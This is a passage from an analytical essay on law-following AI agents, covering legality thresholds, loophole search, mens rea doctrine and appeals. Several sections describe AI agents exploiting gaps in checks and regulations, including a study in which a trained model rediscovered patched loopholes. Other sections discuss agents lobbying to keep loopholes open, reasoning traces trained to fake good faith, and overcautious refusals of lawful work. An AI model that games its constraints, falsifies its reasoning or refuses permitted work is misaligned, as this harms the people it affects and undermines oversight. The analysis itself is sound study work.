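An agent that refuses any act whose estimated chance of being illegal exceeds a threshold can make two kinds of mistake. It can permit an illegal act (a false permission) or refuse a legal one (a false refusal). For a given quality of legal judgment, lowering the threshold reduces false permissions but increases false refusals. Reducing both requires better judgment. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 proposals, 100 of them illegal. At a threshold of 20 per cent, it might permit 10 illegal proposals and refuse 30 legal ones, while at 2 per cent it might permit 2 illegal proposals and refuse 250 legal ones.

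False refusals can do serious harm. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that has to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. A weapon that is too permissive harms civilians, but one that is too cautious may refuse to engage a lawful target and leave the soldiers who rely on it exposed. In the landlord's case, an agent that wrongly judges it unlawful to send a plumber into a locked flat could let a burst pipe ruin the flat below.

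Refusals may also affect some people more than others. The same proceedings describe an agent that has learned from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman, and so break anti-discrimination law while trying to comply with other laws. The man may never find out. A tenant who receives an unlawful charge has a letter to show a tribunal, but an agent that silently drops a lawful plan usually leaves no evidence to support a complaint.

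False permissions look easier to limit, but a threshold on the estimated chance of illegality may not limit them among the plans the agent carries out. If the agent's estimates are well calibrated, one in 20 of the plans it rates as 5 per cent likely to be illegal really is illegal, and at most 5 per cent of all the plans that pass a 5 per cent threshold are. That rate may not hold for the plans the agent carries out, because it picks the passing plan that benefits its principal most rather than one at random.

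### How search finds the holes

The main objection to the structural argument is that when an agent searches for the best plan its legality check permits, it is also searching for the check's mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the plans an agent considers are illegal, and each of these is more profitable than any legal plan. Suppose also that the check has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each illegal plan and never refuses a legal one. Any given plan then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being both illegal and approved.

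An agent that carried out the first plan to pass the check would break the law about 0.7 per cent of the time. An agent that compares all the plans picks an illegal one whenever at least one has passed the check. With n plans, the chance of this is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 20 plans and nearly 100 per cent for 2,000. The table also shows results for a check that misses one-hundredth as many illegal plans and, in the last column, for a check whose mistakes all have the same cause.

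| Plans considered | 2% missed, independently | 0.02% missed, independently | 2% chance of one shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 200 | 63% | 1% | 2% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 2% |

To keep the risk constant while the agent considers a hundred times as many plans, its designers need a check with a miss rate a hundred times lower. The example also makes the favorable assumption that the check judges every illegal plan equally well. The most profitable illegal plans may well be unusual, and a check that learned from ordinary cases is more likely to misjudge those.

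However, assuming that misses are independent may overstate the risk, because several misses often have one cause, such as a misread section of the housing statute. In the last column, there is a 2 per cent chance that the check has misread the one rule that every illegal plan breaks. Either all of those plans pass or none do, so a longer search adds almost nothing to the risk. Most real agents would fall between these extremes. An agent that applies 50 rules, with an independent 2 per cent chance of misreading each, has a 64 per cent chance of misreading at least one, and a wide enough search will probably find a plan that exploits the error.

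A legal error harms more people when many users rely on the same agent. If 10,000 landlords use one agent, its misreading of the law affects all their tenants. Such an error is at least easier to notice than thousands of unrelated ones, because the tenants will all have the same complaint.

None of these figures measure how much harm the approved plan does. A plan that would seriously hurt someone usually breaks several laws. Changing a tenant's locks, for example, may breach the lease, a housing statute and the criminal law. If the check tests each plan against three such rules and independently misses each violation 2 per cent of the time, it misses all three about 8 times in a million. If 500 of 2,000 plans are of this kind, the chance that the check approves at least one of them is only about 0.4 per cent. This is a better reason to expect bounded losses than the constraint structure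 alone, since it suggests that most of the violations the check misses will be minor or obscure. But it also assumes that the misses are independent, and an agent that wrongly believes the tenant has moved out will miss all three violations together.

### Legal loopholes

A perfect legality check would not stop a plan that is harmful and profitable but legal. The online version of the article by O'Keefe and colleagues lists this problem among its open questions. Law-following agents would have strong incentives to find gaps in the law that lawmakers would want to close if they knew about them, and could exploit those gaps before lawmakers closed them. Exploiting such a gap involves no error of legal judgment, so any tolerance the law has for error is irrelevant.

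Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how readily a language model finds such gaps. They built 72 simulated settings, each with a written regulation and a score to maximise. For 32 settings, they used real regulations whose loopholes had become known, and removed the later amendments. One is modelled on the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves the legal claims against it into a new unit and puts only that unit into bankruptcy. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half of them in invented worlds.

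Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote plans in ordinary language, and a second model worked out their consequences. A plan that broke any prohibition added so far earned no reward. Other plans earned a reward that rose with their score, plus a bonus for beating the previous record. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a prohibition against it and continued the training. The model looked for loopholes without being asked to, because the decision rule requires it to find the most rewarding plan that the rules allow.

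In the settings based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that lawmakers had closed, and 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched one of them. It tended to find loopholes in the order lawmakers had dealt with them, and it also found some that lawmakers have not closed but reformers have proposed closing. Its original training data may have described some of these cases, which is one reason for the invented settings. Another language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. No court assessed whether the plans would have been legal.

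*Legal Zero-Days* (2025), published about a year earlier, reports the more reassuring result that six leading models had only modest success at finding hidden vulnerabilities in legal puzzles written by experts. The difference in tasks may matter as much as the date. Those models had to find a flaw by legal reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues rewarded theirs over many attempts for plans that worked.

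The repeated bans in that experiment illustrate what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If designers forbid an agent's preferred plan but leave its aim unchanged, it will turn to the most similar plan that the ban does not cover. When a legislature bans deductions for repainting, the landlord's agent may introduce a "redecoration fee" at the start of the tenancy. If the legislature bans that too, the agent may charge new tenants a higher rent for freshly painted flats. That is probably what the legislature wanted, because tenants can see the price before they sign. So bans can sometimes steer an agent towards something acceptable, but they don't guarantee it.

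### Penalties, limited search and patching

Designers could apply a graded penalty for legal risk as well as a threshold. An agent with only a threshold treats a 1 per cent risk the same as a 4.9 per cent risk, so it will drift towards the limit whenever riskier plans score higher. A penalty makes it prefer the safer of two similar plans. The penalty can't replace the threshold, though, as the henchman's reasoning about the locks shows. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, larger penalties slowed the search for loopholes but did not stop it.

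Another response is to limit the search. In the worked example, about 0.7 per cent of the plans that pass the check are illegal. If the agent picks at random from the most profitable tenth of a large set of passing plans, its chance of picking an illegal one is about 7 per cent, compared with near certainty if it always takes the best. This kind of method, called quantilisation, gives up some profit in exchange for a limit on risk that does not worsen as the search grows. But limiting the search may not help much against loopholes that are easy to find. In Liu and colleagues' real-regulation settings, the first strategies the trained model found, one per setting, covered 44 per cent of the known loopholes. Without the extra training, the same model found 54 per cent when the researchers simply sampled many plans from it.

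Lawmakers could also use the same tools to find the gaps first. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) found loopholes in a worked tax case by searching a formal version of the rules, and suggested that with enough computing power the public could test every new law this way. The main obstacle was translating the law into formal rules, which language models did not do well enough. Liu and colleagues also see loophole discovery as a way to audit regulations, but they found no sign that patching eventually produces a stable set of rules. Each patch redirected the model towards subtler loopholes, and patches written by language models often closed only the shallow ones. Their simulated regulator also responded after every round of training, while a real legislature may need years to respond.

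The agents may also influence how the law is patched, which adds to the problem of delay. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the prospect of AI agents that help produce and enforce the laws they are supposed to follow. Lobbying is legal in most countries, so a law-following agent whose principal profits from a loophole could lobby to keep it open without breaking the law.

Designers could instead tell agents to read laws by their purpose and to avoid any gap that the legislature would obviously close. This would deal with the redecoration fee. But people are entitled to arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and an agent that guessed at the legislature's purpose would refuse much lawful planning. A broad standard such as good faith is harder to get around than a narrow, precise rule, but it leaves the agent less sure what it may do.

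### Whether the advantage belongs to law

The structural argument applies to moral constraints as well as legal ones. Developers could give an agent moral side-constraints, such as never deceiving anyone or never leaving a family without shelter, and let it serve its principal within them. O'Keefe and colleagues describe value alignment this way. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of deception would refuse to make some honest statements and would make some misleading ones, but it would not reorganise the world to fit that idea.

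Yudkowsky's argument is about moral goals. Comparing a legal constraint with a moral goal changes both the standard, from morality to law, and its role, from goal to constraint. Most of the difference in safety comes from the change in role. Moral constraints also have the same weakness as legal ones, because if a moral check misses 2 per cent of bad plans, a long enough search will find one of them.

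The two kinds of constraint may work better together than either alone. Suppose a moral check covers the same illegal plans as the legal check and also misses 2 per cent of them, independently of the legal check's errors. An illegal plan then gets past both checks only 0.04 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of 2,000 plans does so falls from near certainty to 18 per cent. The moral check might also catch some harmful plans that are legal. Kolt and colleagues allow for combining the two, since they present legal alignment as a lower bound that complements other approaches.

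As a source of constraints, law still has the advantages of authoritative sources and precise wording. O'Keefe and colleagues add that legal arguments are easier to assess than ethical ones. For example, the landlord's lawyer can verify more when an agent cites section 12 of a housing act than when it says only that a charge would be unfair.

Written law and decided cases also give the threshold a clearer meaning. Designers can compare forecasts such as "There is a 5 per cent chance that a court would reject this charge" with actual rulings over many cases, and adjust the agent if it is overconfident. They could compare its moral judgments with survey answers or an ethics panel's verdicts, but people who disagree with the panel would have no reason to accept the score.

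These advantages are matters of degree. Much of the law consists of standards such as reasonable care, and the workshop proceedings cite the view that no abstract calculation can settle what counts as a military advantage in the law of war. A company can also write moral rules for its agents in language as precise as a statute's. *Law-Following AI 1* defines "laws" as any defined set of rules of human origin, and says it does not much matter whether a legislature has enacted them. A written moral code would meet that definition, and a reader commented on the post that a rule requiring an AI system to let people switch it off would too. A company's code would still lack the large body of past decisions that shows how courts have applied a statute to unexpected facts, and it would have no independent court to settle disagreements about its meaning.

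## Excuses for honest mistakes: mens rea and good-faith reliance

Precise wording and decided cases help an agent avoid legal mistakes. People who say that the law forgives mistakes usually mean that a court will later consider what the person who broke a rule knew and intended. Several doctrines apply at that stage. Under some, an honest mistake counts as compliance, while under others the person has still broken the law but is spared the consequences.

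### The act and the state of mind

Most serious crimes require both an act and a mental state, which lawyers call the *actus reus* and the *mens rea*. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel has performed the act of theft. If she thought the suitcase was hers, she lacked the mental state and did not commit theft.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has four grades of mental state. A person causes a result purposely if she consciously aims to cause it, and knowingly if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She causes it recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if she should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. For recklessness and negligence, her conduct must also depart grossly from what a law-abiding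 or reasonable person would do. If an offence's definition names no mental state, the prosecution must normally prove at least recklessness.

These grades are awkward to apply to software that estimates probabilities. Suppose an AI agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that a flat is damp and advertises the flat as dry. If a person did that, the estimate would be good evidence of recklessness, whereas a landlord who never thought about damp would be negligent at worst. Such rules give the landlord a reason to prefer an agent that doesn't look into damp. The Code limits this tactic by counting awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it is untrue.

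### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

Under the Code, a mistake of fact or law is a defence if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. Suppose that theft requires knowing that the property is someone else's, and a human letting agent sells a wardrobe that a tenant has left in a flat. If he confused two flats and thought the wardrobe was the landlord's, he made a mistake of fact and committed no theft. He also committed no theft if he wrongly believed that landlords come to own whatever tenants leave behind, because this mistake about property law meant he didn't know the wardrobe was the tenant's. But if he knew whose it was and merely thought that selling it wasn't a crime, he has no defence.

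So the saying that ignorance of the law is no excuse applies mainly to ignorance of the criminal prohibition itself. An AI agent's legal error could be about that prohibition or about another law that the prohibition depends on. The 400-euro repainting charge, for example, rests on a misreading of tenancy law. If a prosecutor called the deduction theft, a human who had made the same mistake could reply that he thought the money belonged to the landlord.

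The Code also has a rule for people who commit a different offence from the one they thought they were committing. Someone who steals an old master, believing it to be a cheap copy, can be convicted only of the offence he would have committed if it had been a copy. This limits his punishment to that for the offence he thought he was committing, but the owner has still lost the old master.

### Reliance on official advice

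Chin, Fontaine and colleagues explain in *The Mistake of Law Defense and an Unconstitutional Provision of the Model Penal Code* that at common law a person had no defence even if he reasonably relied on an official's advice that his act was legal. Section 2.04(3) of the *Model Penal Code* does allow a defence if he didn't know of the law and the government had not made it reasonably available, or if he reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong. The statement must appear in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permit, or an official interpretation from the body responsible for that law. The defendant has to prove either defence on the balance of probabilities.

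American courts state the test in different ways. According to *When Mistake-of-Law Is a Defense*, one court asks whether the reliance was reasonable given who gave the advice, which point of law it concerned and what it said. Some courts base the defence on the constitutional right to due process.

The Code's list leaves out private lawyers, software vendors and legal AI models. If an AI agent follows a housing regulator's published guidance, the landlord who acts on its work may have the defence. If it follows the advice of a commercial legal model, she has no defence under section 2.04(3), however good the model usually is. The outcome is less clear if the agent consulted a chatbot on the regulator's own website, since a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer counts as an official interpretation.

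### A pilot's beliefs about income tax

For a few offences, the required mental state includes knowing the law. The leading American example is *Cheek v. United States* (1991). John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing income tax returns after 1979 and at one point claimed 60 withholding allowances. Prosecutors charged him with wilfully failing to file returns and wilfully attempting to evade tax. He testified that seminars and his own study had convinced him that he was acting lawfully. The trial judge told the jurors that only a reasonable misunderstanding of the law could help him.

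The Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. To act wilfully in a tax case is to violate a known legal duty voluntarily and intentionally, so someone who honestly believes he has no such duty does not act wilfully, however unreasonable his belief. If the jurors accepted that Cheek really believed the tax code did not treat wages as income, they could not find that he had wilfully failed to report them. The Court reasoned that Congress had softened the usual rule because tax law is so complex. But Cheek's belief that the tax was unconstitutional was no defence, because it showed that he knew what the code required and had decided it was invalid. He could have paid the tax and sued for a refund. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts rather than acquitting him.

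This is about as close as criminal law comes to treating an approximate grasp of the law as good enough. A taxpayer who honestly misunderstands the code commits no tax crime, though he still owes the tax. The distinction between misunderstanding a law and rejecting it would also be useful for AI agents. An agent that misreads a rent-control statute resembles the confused taxpayer, while one that concludes the statute is void resembles Cheek when he argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional. Designers could tell such an agent to comply and then contest the law through the proper channels, as the Court said Cheek should have done.

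### Police mistakes

Two decisions about the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, concern mistakes by the state. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), a police sergeant stopped a car because one of its two brake lights was out. The owner, Nicholas Heien, agreed to a search, and the police found cocaine. A state court later decided that North Carolina law required only one working brake light, so Heien argued that the stop had been unlawful.

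The justices disagreed, reasoning that the amendment requires officers to be reasonable rather than perfect, and that a reasonable mistake about the law can justify a stop just as a reasonable mistake of fact can. The vehicle code was confusing because one provision required "a stop lamp" while another required all of a car's original rear lamps to work. Unlike in *Cheek*, the mistake has to be objectively reasonable, so an officer gains nothing by not studying the law. The state still could not have punished Heien for the brake light. But the police stopped him even though he had obeyed the traffic law, so excusing the mistake benefited the officer and left Heien worse off.

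In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a search had been unlawful. Police in Burbank, California, had watched suspected drug dealers, shown their application for a search warrant to several prosecutors and obtained the warrant from a judge. Lower courts found that the application did not establish sufficient grounds for a warrant. American courts often exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but the majority allowed this evidence because exclusion is meant to deter police misconduct and these officers had reasonably trusted the judge. The majority acknowledged that the wrong is "fully accomplished" by the search, and that excluding the evidence would not cure it.

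The exception does not apply if the officer misled the judge with statements that he knew were false or made recklessly, if the judge abandoned his neutral role, or if the warrant was so plainly defective that no officer could reasonably have relied on it. If an AI agent submits doubtful plans to a Counselor, as Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2022, the Counselor's approval should likewise count in the agent's favour only if the agent disclosed the relevant facts and the Counselor actually evaluated the plan.

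### Strict liability

Some rules make no allowance for honest mistakes. The *Model Penal Code* requires no mental state for minor offences called violations, or for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant liability to be absolute. Outside criminal law, a tenant who is owed his deposit can generally claim it whatever the landlord believed. Many of a letting agent's likely mistakes, such as a late payment, a missing notice or a charge that the lease doesn't allow, fall under rules like these. Mens rea matters most for serious crimes, which such an agent should seldom be at risk of committing.

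| Rule | Mistake covered | What the person who erred avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mental element | A mistake that rules out the required state of mind | Conviction, because there was no offence | The harm and any civil claim |
| Section 2.04(3) | Reasonable reliance on an official statement of law | Conviction | The harm and any civil claim |
| *Cheek* | An honest misunderstanding of tax law, even an unreasonable one | Conviction for a wilful tax crime | The tax debt |
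| *Heien* | An officer's reasonable misreading of the law | A finding that the stop was unconstitutional | The stop and the search |
| *Leon* | Reasonable reliance on a defective warrant | Exclusion of the evidence | The unlawful search |
| Strict liability | None | Nothing | The harm and full liability |

### Compliance and excuse

In *Cheek* and *Heien*, the standard allows for some mistakes. A taxpayer who honestly misunderstands his duty has not committed the crime, and an officer who makes a reasonable mistake has not violated the Fourth Amendment. Approximate compliance with such a standard counts as full compliance. Under Section 2.04(3) and *Leon*, someone has done what the law prohibits, and the doctrine only removes a consequence. Both are excuses in the ordinary sense, though strictly *Leon* limits a remedy rather than excusing a person.

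Rules with a mental element make value loading easier. An agent can avoid committing fraud without knowing much of the law of fraud, as long as it never tries to deceive anyone and takes some care over what it asserts. Murder and theft are similar. For many of the crimes that matter most, a developer can remove much of the risk by giving an agent decent aims and ordinary caution, even if the agent knows the law poorly.

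The mental element is also somewhat related to how much harm follows. An agent that intends to deceive a tenant will try another story if the tenant doubts the first, whereas a mistaken agent will usually stop when the tenant points out the mistake. To that extent, a law against intentional deception targets the more dangerous kind of agent. But the argument is weaker for an agent that searches widely for profitable plans. Each of its errors can be honest even if together they steadily transfer money from tenants to landlords, and a court that examined a single charge would find only a misreading.

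Suppose an agent publishes 10,000 advertisements for flats, and 100 of them overstate the flat's size because the measurements in the landlord's files are wrong. If the offence requires knowing that the statement is false, the agent has committed no offence. But it has still misled the readers of those 100 advertisements, some of whom will sign a lease because of the error.

### How a court could tell what an agent knew

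Applying this to AI agents requires a way to decide what an agent knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several in *Law-Following AI*. A court could rely on objective signs, as it does with people, and infer intent from the principal's instructions and the developer's training methods. It could read the chain of thought, the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer. Or it could use interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal computations in terms people understand, to find out whether the model foresaw a result and treated it as a reason to act. They expect that courts could combine all three, much as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for corporations.

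One of their suggestions about objective signs would leave little room for honest ignorance. An agent might count as knowing anything entered into it while it was running, and perhaps also anything repeated often enough in its training data. A model that had seen the deposit rule thousands of times in training would then count as knowing it. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues also cite tests in which an earlier generation of models recalled legal rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time, and a model may fail to recall a rule from its training when the rule matters.

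Recorded reasoning is better evidence only while nobody has a reason to tamper with it. If good faith leads to acquittal, a developer might train an agent to write reasoning that sounds like good faith. Training that rewards agents for avoiding liability could have this effect without anyone intending it. The advertisements are an easier case because the landlord's files show what information the agent had, regardless of what it wrote about its motives.

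O'Keefe and colleagues also consider dropping the mental-state requirement. A legislature could create a parallel offence for AI agents, which they mark with an asterisk as "deceptive business practice*". An agent would commit it by making the false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Another option is a separate criminal code for AI agents in which offences have no mental elements, or only objective substitutes for them.

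Suppose that a careful reader of the landlord's files would have noticed 20 of the 100 errors in the advertisements. An agent would commit 20 offences under the asterisk rule and 100 under a code with no mental elements. So the asterisk rule still excuses some honest mistakes, though fewer for a very capable agent than for a person, while the stricter code excuses none. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that public policy should focus more on whether agents make harmful false statements than on whether they are morally culpable. That priority is sensible, but anyone who accepts it can't also count the leniency of mens rea as something that makes legal errors safe.

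The proceedings of the 2025 workshop on law-following AI distinguish realists about mental states, who want to know the state the subject actually experiences, from interpretivists, who attribute whatever state best makes sense of the subject's future behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants in a poll split evenly between the two views for humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems. Many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI at all.

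The choice affects which agents are acquitted under a law that requires knowledge. A realist who thinks that AI agents experience nothing will conclude that they never know or intend anything in the sense he cares about, so the law would acquit the AI henchman along with the agent that misread its files. An interpretivist can tell the two apart by their records. If every mistake favours the landlord, the best way to predict the next letter may be to suppose that the agent is trying to keep the money.

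### Who benefits when the agent is excused

An excuse spares a person prison or a fine. An AI agent has no liberty or money of its own to lose, so its innocence matters only if it reduces what somebody else owes. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues note the worry that treating AI agents as having legal duties could deflect attention from the companies that build them. Some participants had the opposite worry, that an agent with duties would also need rights, including the right to raise a defence.

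Whether an agent's excuse also protects its deployer or developer depends on how that company's own liability works. Employers are generally liable for the wrongs their employees commit at work. If that rule covered AI agents, a finding that the agent had made a reasonable mistake and done no wrong would also protect the company using it. If developers instead owe a duty of reasonable care, their liability depends on whether they built and tested the agent properly, and the agent's good faith on one occasion is little evidence of that. One proposal discussed at the workshop would lower the standard of care for developers when the AI itself behaved more reasonably. *Law-Following AI* lists strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that is not law-following. Even this would leave open whether an agent that tries to comply and fails counts as law-following.

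Another proposal from the workshop uses injury rates instead of mental states. An AI system would behave unreasonably if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose the combined rate for wrongly withheld deposits is 3 per cent. An agent with a rate of 2 per cent that handles 60,000 departures a year would pass this test, although it would wrong 1,200 tenants. That may be acceptable if 1,800 would be wronged otherwise. But if every landlord used the same agent, its rate would be the combined rate, and it could never fail the test.

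Sometimes nobody needs an excuse because nobody is liable. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who vindictively withholds a prisoner's medicine and permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he would have no one to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the staff were deceived and the state is assumed to be immune. American constitutional law forbids deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs. If the warden had instead made an honest mistake in reading the medical file, that would not be deliberate indifference, and the prisoner's constitutional claim would probably fail even against a human.

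Lawmakers and courts have only begun to deal with these questions. Kolt and colleagues point to two recent statutes on frontier models, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both refer to the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. That wording doesn't settle how to treat honest mistakes, because a human who takes property by mistake has not committed theft. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are clearer. According to the workshop proceedings, they cover systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The lack of human intention can count against a company as well as for it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot caused a teenager's suicide, an American court declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected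 speech, and took seriously the argument that such speech requires a human's expressive choice.

There is still a reason to tolerate some honest mistakes by AI agents. A deployer who pays heavily for every error will make the agent more cautious about legal risk, and the agent will refuse more lawful requests. This supports moderate penalties for mistakes that a well-designed agent would also make. The argument doesn't rest on fairness to the agent, whereas fairness is the main reason for excusing people.

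### Whether morality excuses too

Morality also makes allowances for honest mistakes. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions because she misremembers the street has not lied, since lying requires saying what one believes to be false. Many other moral wrongs, such as cruelty and betrayal, also depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. A moral constraint against lying therefore makes the same allowance for an AI agent's honest mistakes as the law of fraud does.

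Philosophers disagree about whether people who know the facts but are mistaken about right and wrong are to blame for what they do. Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), discusses a slaveholder in the ancient world who, like everyone around him, never doubted that slavery was permissible. Rosen argues that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance. That requires some earlier failure, such as refusing to think the matter through, and he must be to blame for that failure too. If he failed because he didn't know any better, the same question arises again. The regress ends only where he did something he knew to be wrong. The slaveholder may never have done so, in which case he wronged his slaves but is not to blame. Michael Zimmerman had given a similar argument in 1997 and concluded that people are to blame far less often than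 most of us think.

Elizabeth Harman replies in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that moral ignorance generally does not excuse. She accepts that ignorance of ordinary facts can. But in her view a person can be to blame for a moral belief even if he never mishandled the evidence, because holding the belief can itself involve caring too little about what matters. The slaveholder knows that his slaves suffer but doesn't give their suffering enough weight. The dispute is about whether blame must trace back to knowing wrongdoing.

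By default, criminal law is closer to Harman's position, since it often excuses ignorance of the facts but usually not ignorance of the prohibition. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, morality is more forgiving than the *Model Penal Code*. Neither view supports the idea that the law excuses honest mistakes and morality does not, and neither changes how much the slaves suffered.

The law has a practical advantage in that it sets out, at least roughly, which mistakes it excuses. A designer can learn from statutes and cases that an agent must know deposit deadlines exactly, because good faith may not excuse missing one, but needs only a rougher knowledge of fraud law. A company that wrote a moral code for its agents could also specify which mistakes it excuses, but it would have to decide that for itself.

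## Appeals, remedies and later correction by courts

Excusing a legal mistake helps the person who made it, but the person it hurt needs someone to stop the mistake or make up for it. Courts have several procedures for doing so. If an AI agent's legal errors are easier to recover from than errors in its values, these procedures are the most likely reason.

### From a temporary order to a change in the law

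Suppose the landlord's agent deducts 400 euros for repainting, the tenant complains, and a housing tribunal wrongly upholds the deduction. The tenant's options depend on the country, but American law has a version of each usual step.

A court can keep things as they are while it considers a dispute. An injunction orders someone to do or stop doing something, and a stay suspends a decision until a higher court has reviewed it. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court told judges considering a stay to ask whether the applicant is likely to win, whether he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the stay would affect other people, and what the public interest requires. A tenant who stands to lose 400 euros would probably not get a stay, because the landlord can repay the money later, but a tenant who faces eviction has a better chance.

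If the tenant appeals, rules called standards of review determine how closely the higher court examines the decision. American appeal courts usually decide questions of law afresh, but they accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong. The higher court would therefore usually decide for itself whether fading counts as damage, but accept the trial judge's finding on whether the tenant's walls were faded or scratched. This makes appeals better at correcting an agent's misreading of the law than its mistakes about the facts.

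The higher court may also find an error but let the decision stand because the error didn't change the result. If the tenant had burned holes in the floor that cost more than 400 euros to repair, the landlord could keep the money even though the tribunal misread the rule about walls. This doctrine of harmless error is probably the closest the law comes to holding that small mistakes don't matter, but a court applies it only after checking that the error's effect was small.

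If the error did matter, the court can set the decision aside, which cancels its legal effect. O'Keefe and colleagues note that courts can do the same to unlawful decisions by government agencies and to contracts that someone signed because of a fraudulent or material misrepresentation. A material misrepresentation doesn't have to be fraudulent, so a tenant who took a flat because the agent's advertisement overstated its size might be able to cancel the lease even if the agent made an honest mistake and committed no offence. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could also make an AI agent's official acts void unless someone had shown before deployment that the agent was law-following.

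Cancelling a decision does not undo its physical effects. Courts award damages for those, so victims get money in place of what they lost.

Mistakes by the highest court can last much longer. In 1942, the Supreme Court allowed states to try many poor defendants for serious crimes without providing a lawyer, and it took 21 years to overrule itself. A legislature can sometimes act faster, though not always in time for the person who lost. In 2007, the Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre plant, had complained too late about being paid less than men. Congress changed the time limit in 2009, but she never received the money a jury had awarded her.

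### Who appeals, and why it matters

A legal system could instead spend the money for its appeal courts on making first decisions more accurate. The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), defends appeals on the ground that losing parties often know when a court has got their case wrong. He argues that a higher court can use this knowledge cheaply because it has to hear only some of the cases. He thinks this also explains why losing parties start appeals, rather than higher courts choosing which decisions to review.

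This works only if losing parties find it worthwhile to appeal against wrong decisions but not right ones. Shavell states the condition in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996). A losing party can expect to gain Rc from an appeal if the decision was wrong and Rn if it was right, and appealing costs c. Rc is larger than Rn because a higher court is more likely to reverse a wrong decision. If c lies between the two, people appeal only against wrong decisions. If c is below Rn, every loser appeals, but the state can charge a fee that raises the total cost into that range. If c is above Rc, nobody appeals, but the state can lower the cost into the range with a subsidy.

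Suppose each case is worth 400 euros and the higher court reverses 70 per cent of the wrong decisions it hears and 20 per cent of the right ones. The expected return from an appeal is then 280 euros if the decision was wrong (Rc) and 80 euros if it was right (Rn), so an appeal that costs 150 euros is worth bringing only against a wrong decision. If an appeal costs 50 euros, a fee of 100 euros raises the cost to 150, and if it costs 350 euros, a subsidy of 200 euros lowers the cost to 150.

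Suppose the tribunal decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If only the losers in those 100 cases appeal, the higher court corrects 70 of the decisions and 30 mistakes remain. If all 1,000 losers appeal, it still corrects 70 but also overturns 180 correct decisions, which leaves 210 mistakes. A court with these error rates makes more mistakes than it corrects unless most of the people who rightly lost do not appeal.

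Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995) argues that if only people with good grounds appealed, a rational judge would infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong, and could reverse it without reading the file. People with bad grounds would then appeal too, and the judge could no longer infer anything from the fact of an appeal. Shavell had proposed that the rules of procedure should forbid the inference, but Schwartz replies that a rational judge would have no reason to follow such a rule once she had an appeal in front of her.

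In his reply, Shavell reports that the civil procedure teachers he asked thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for a decision. That is a fair answer for human judges, who mostly follow such rules. A machine trained on past cases to predict the results of appeals might well learn to use the fact of an appeal as evidence unless its designers prevented it.

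Tenants fit the model poorly for other reasons. Many do not know the deposit rule, so they cannot tell a wrong deduction from a right one. Shavell (2010) also points out that an appellant may not benefit from a reversal as society would, for example when the reversal makes new law. If a company wrongly charges 10,000 tenants 400 euros each every year, a ruling against it would save them 4 million euros a year, but a tenant considering an appeal compares his own 280 euros with his costs. The company can also offer him 500 euros to drop the case.

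AI agents working for tenants could change this. If an agent can check a deposit statement and draft an appeal for 5 euros, far more tenants with good cases will appeal. Tenants with bad cases will too, because the 80 euros they can expect to win is still more than 5. A fee for appealing could separate the two groups again, though it would also deter tenants who can't afford to pay in advance.

The threat of an appeal can prevent some errors. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that decision-makers who expect people to appeal against bad decisions will make better ones, which makes many appeals unnecessary. A letting agent that knows tenants can challenge its deductions has a similar reason to check doubtful charges. But the threat won't make it check a charge it is wrongly sure about.

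### Final decisions that are wrong

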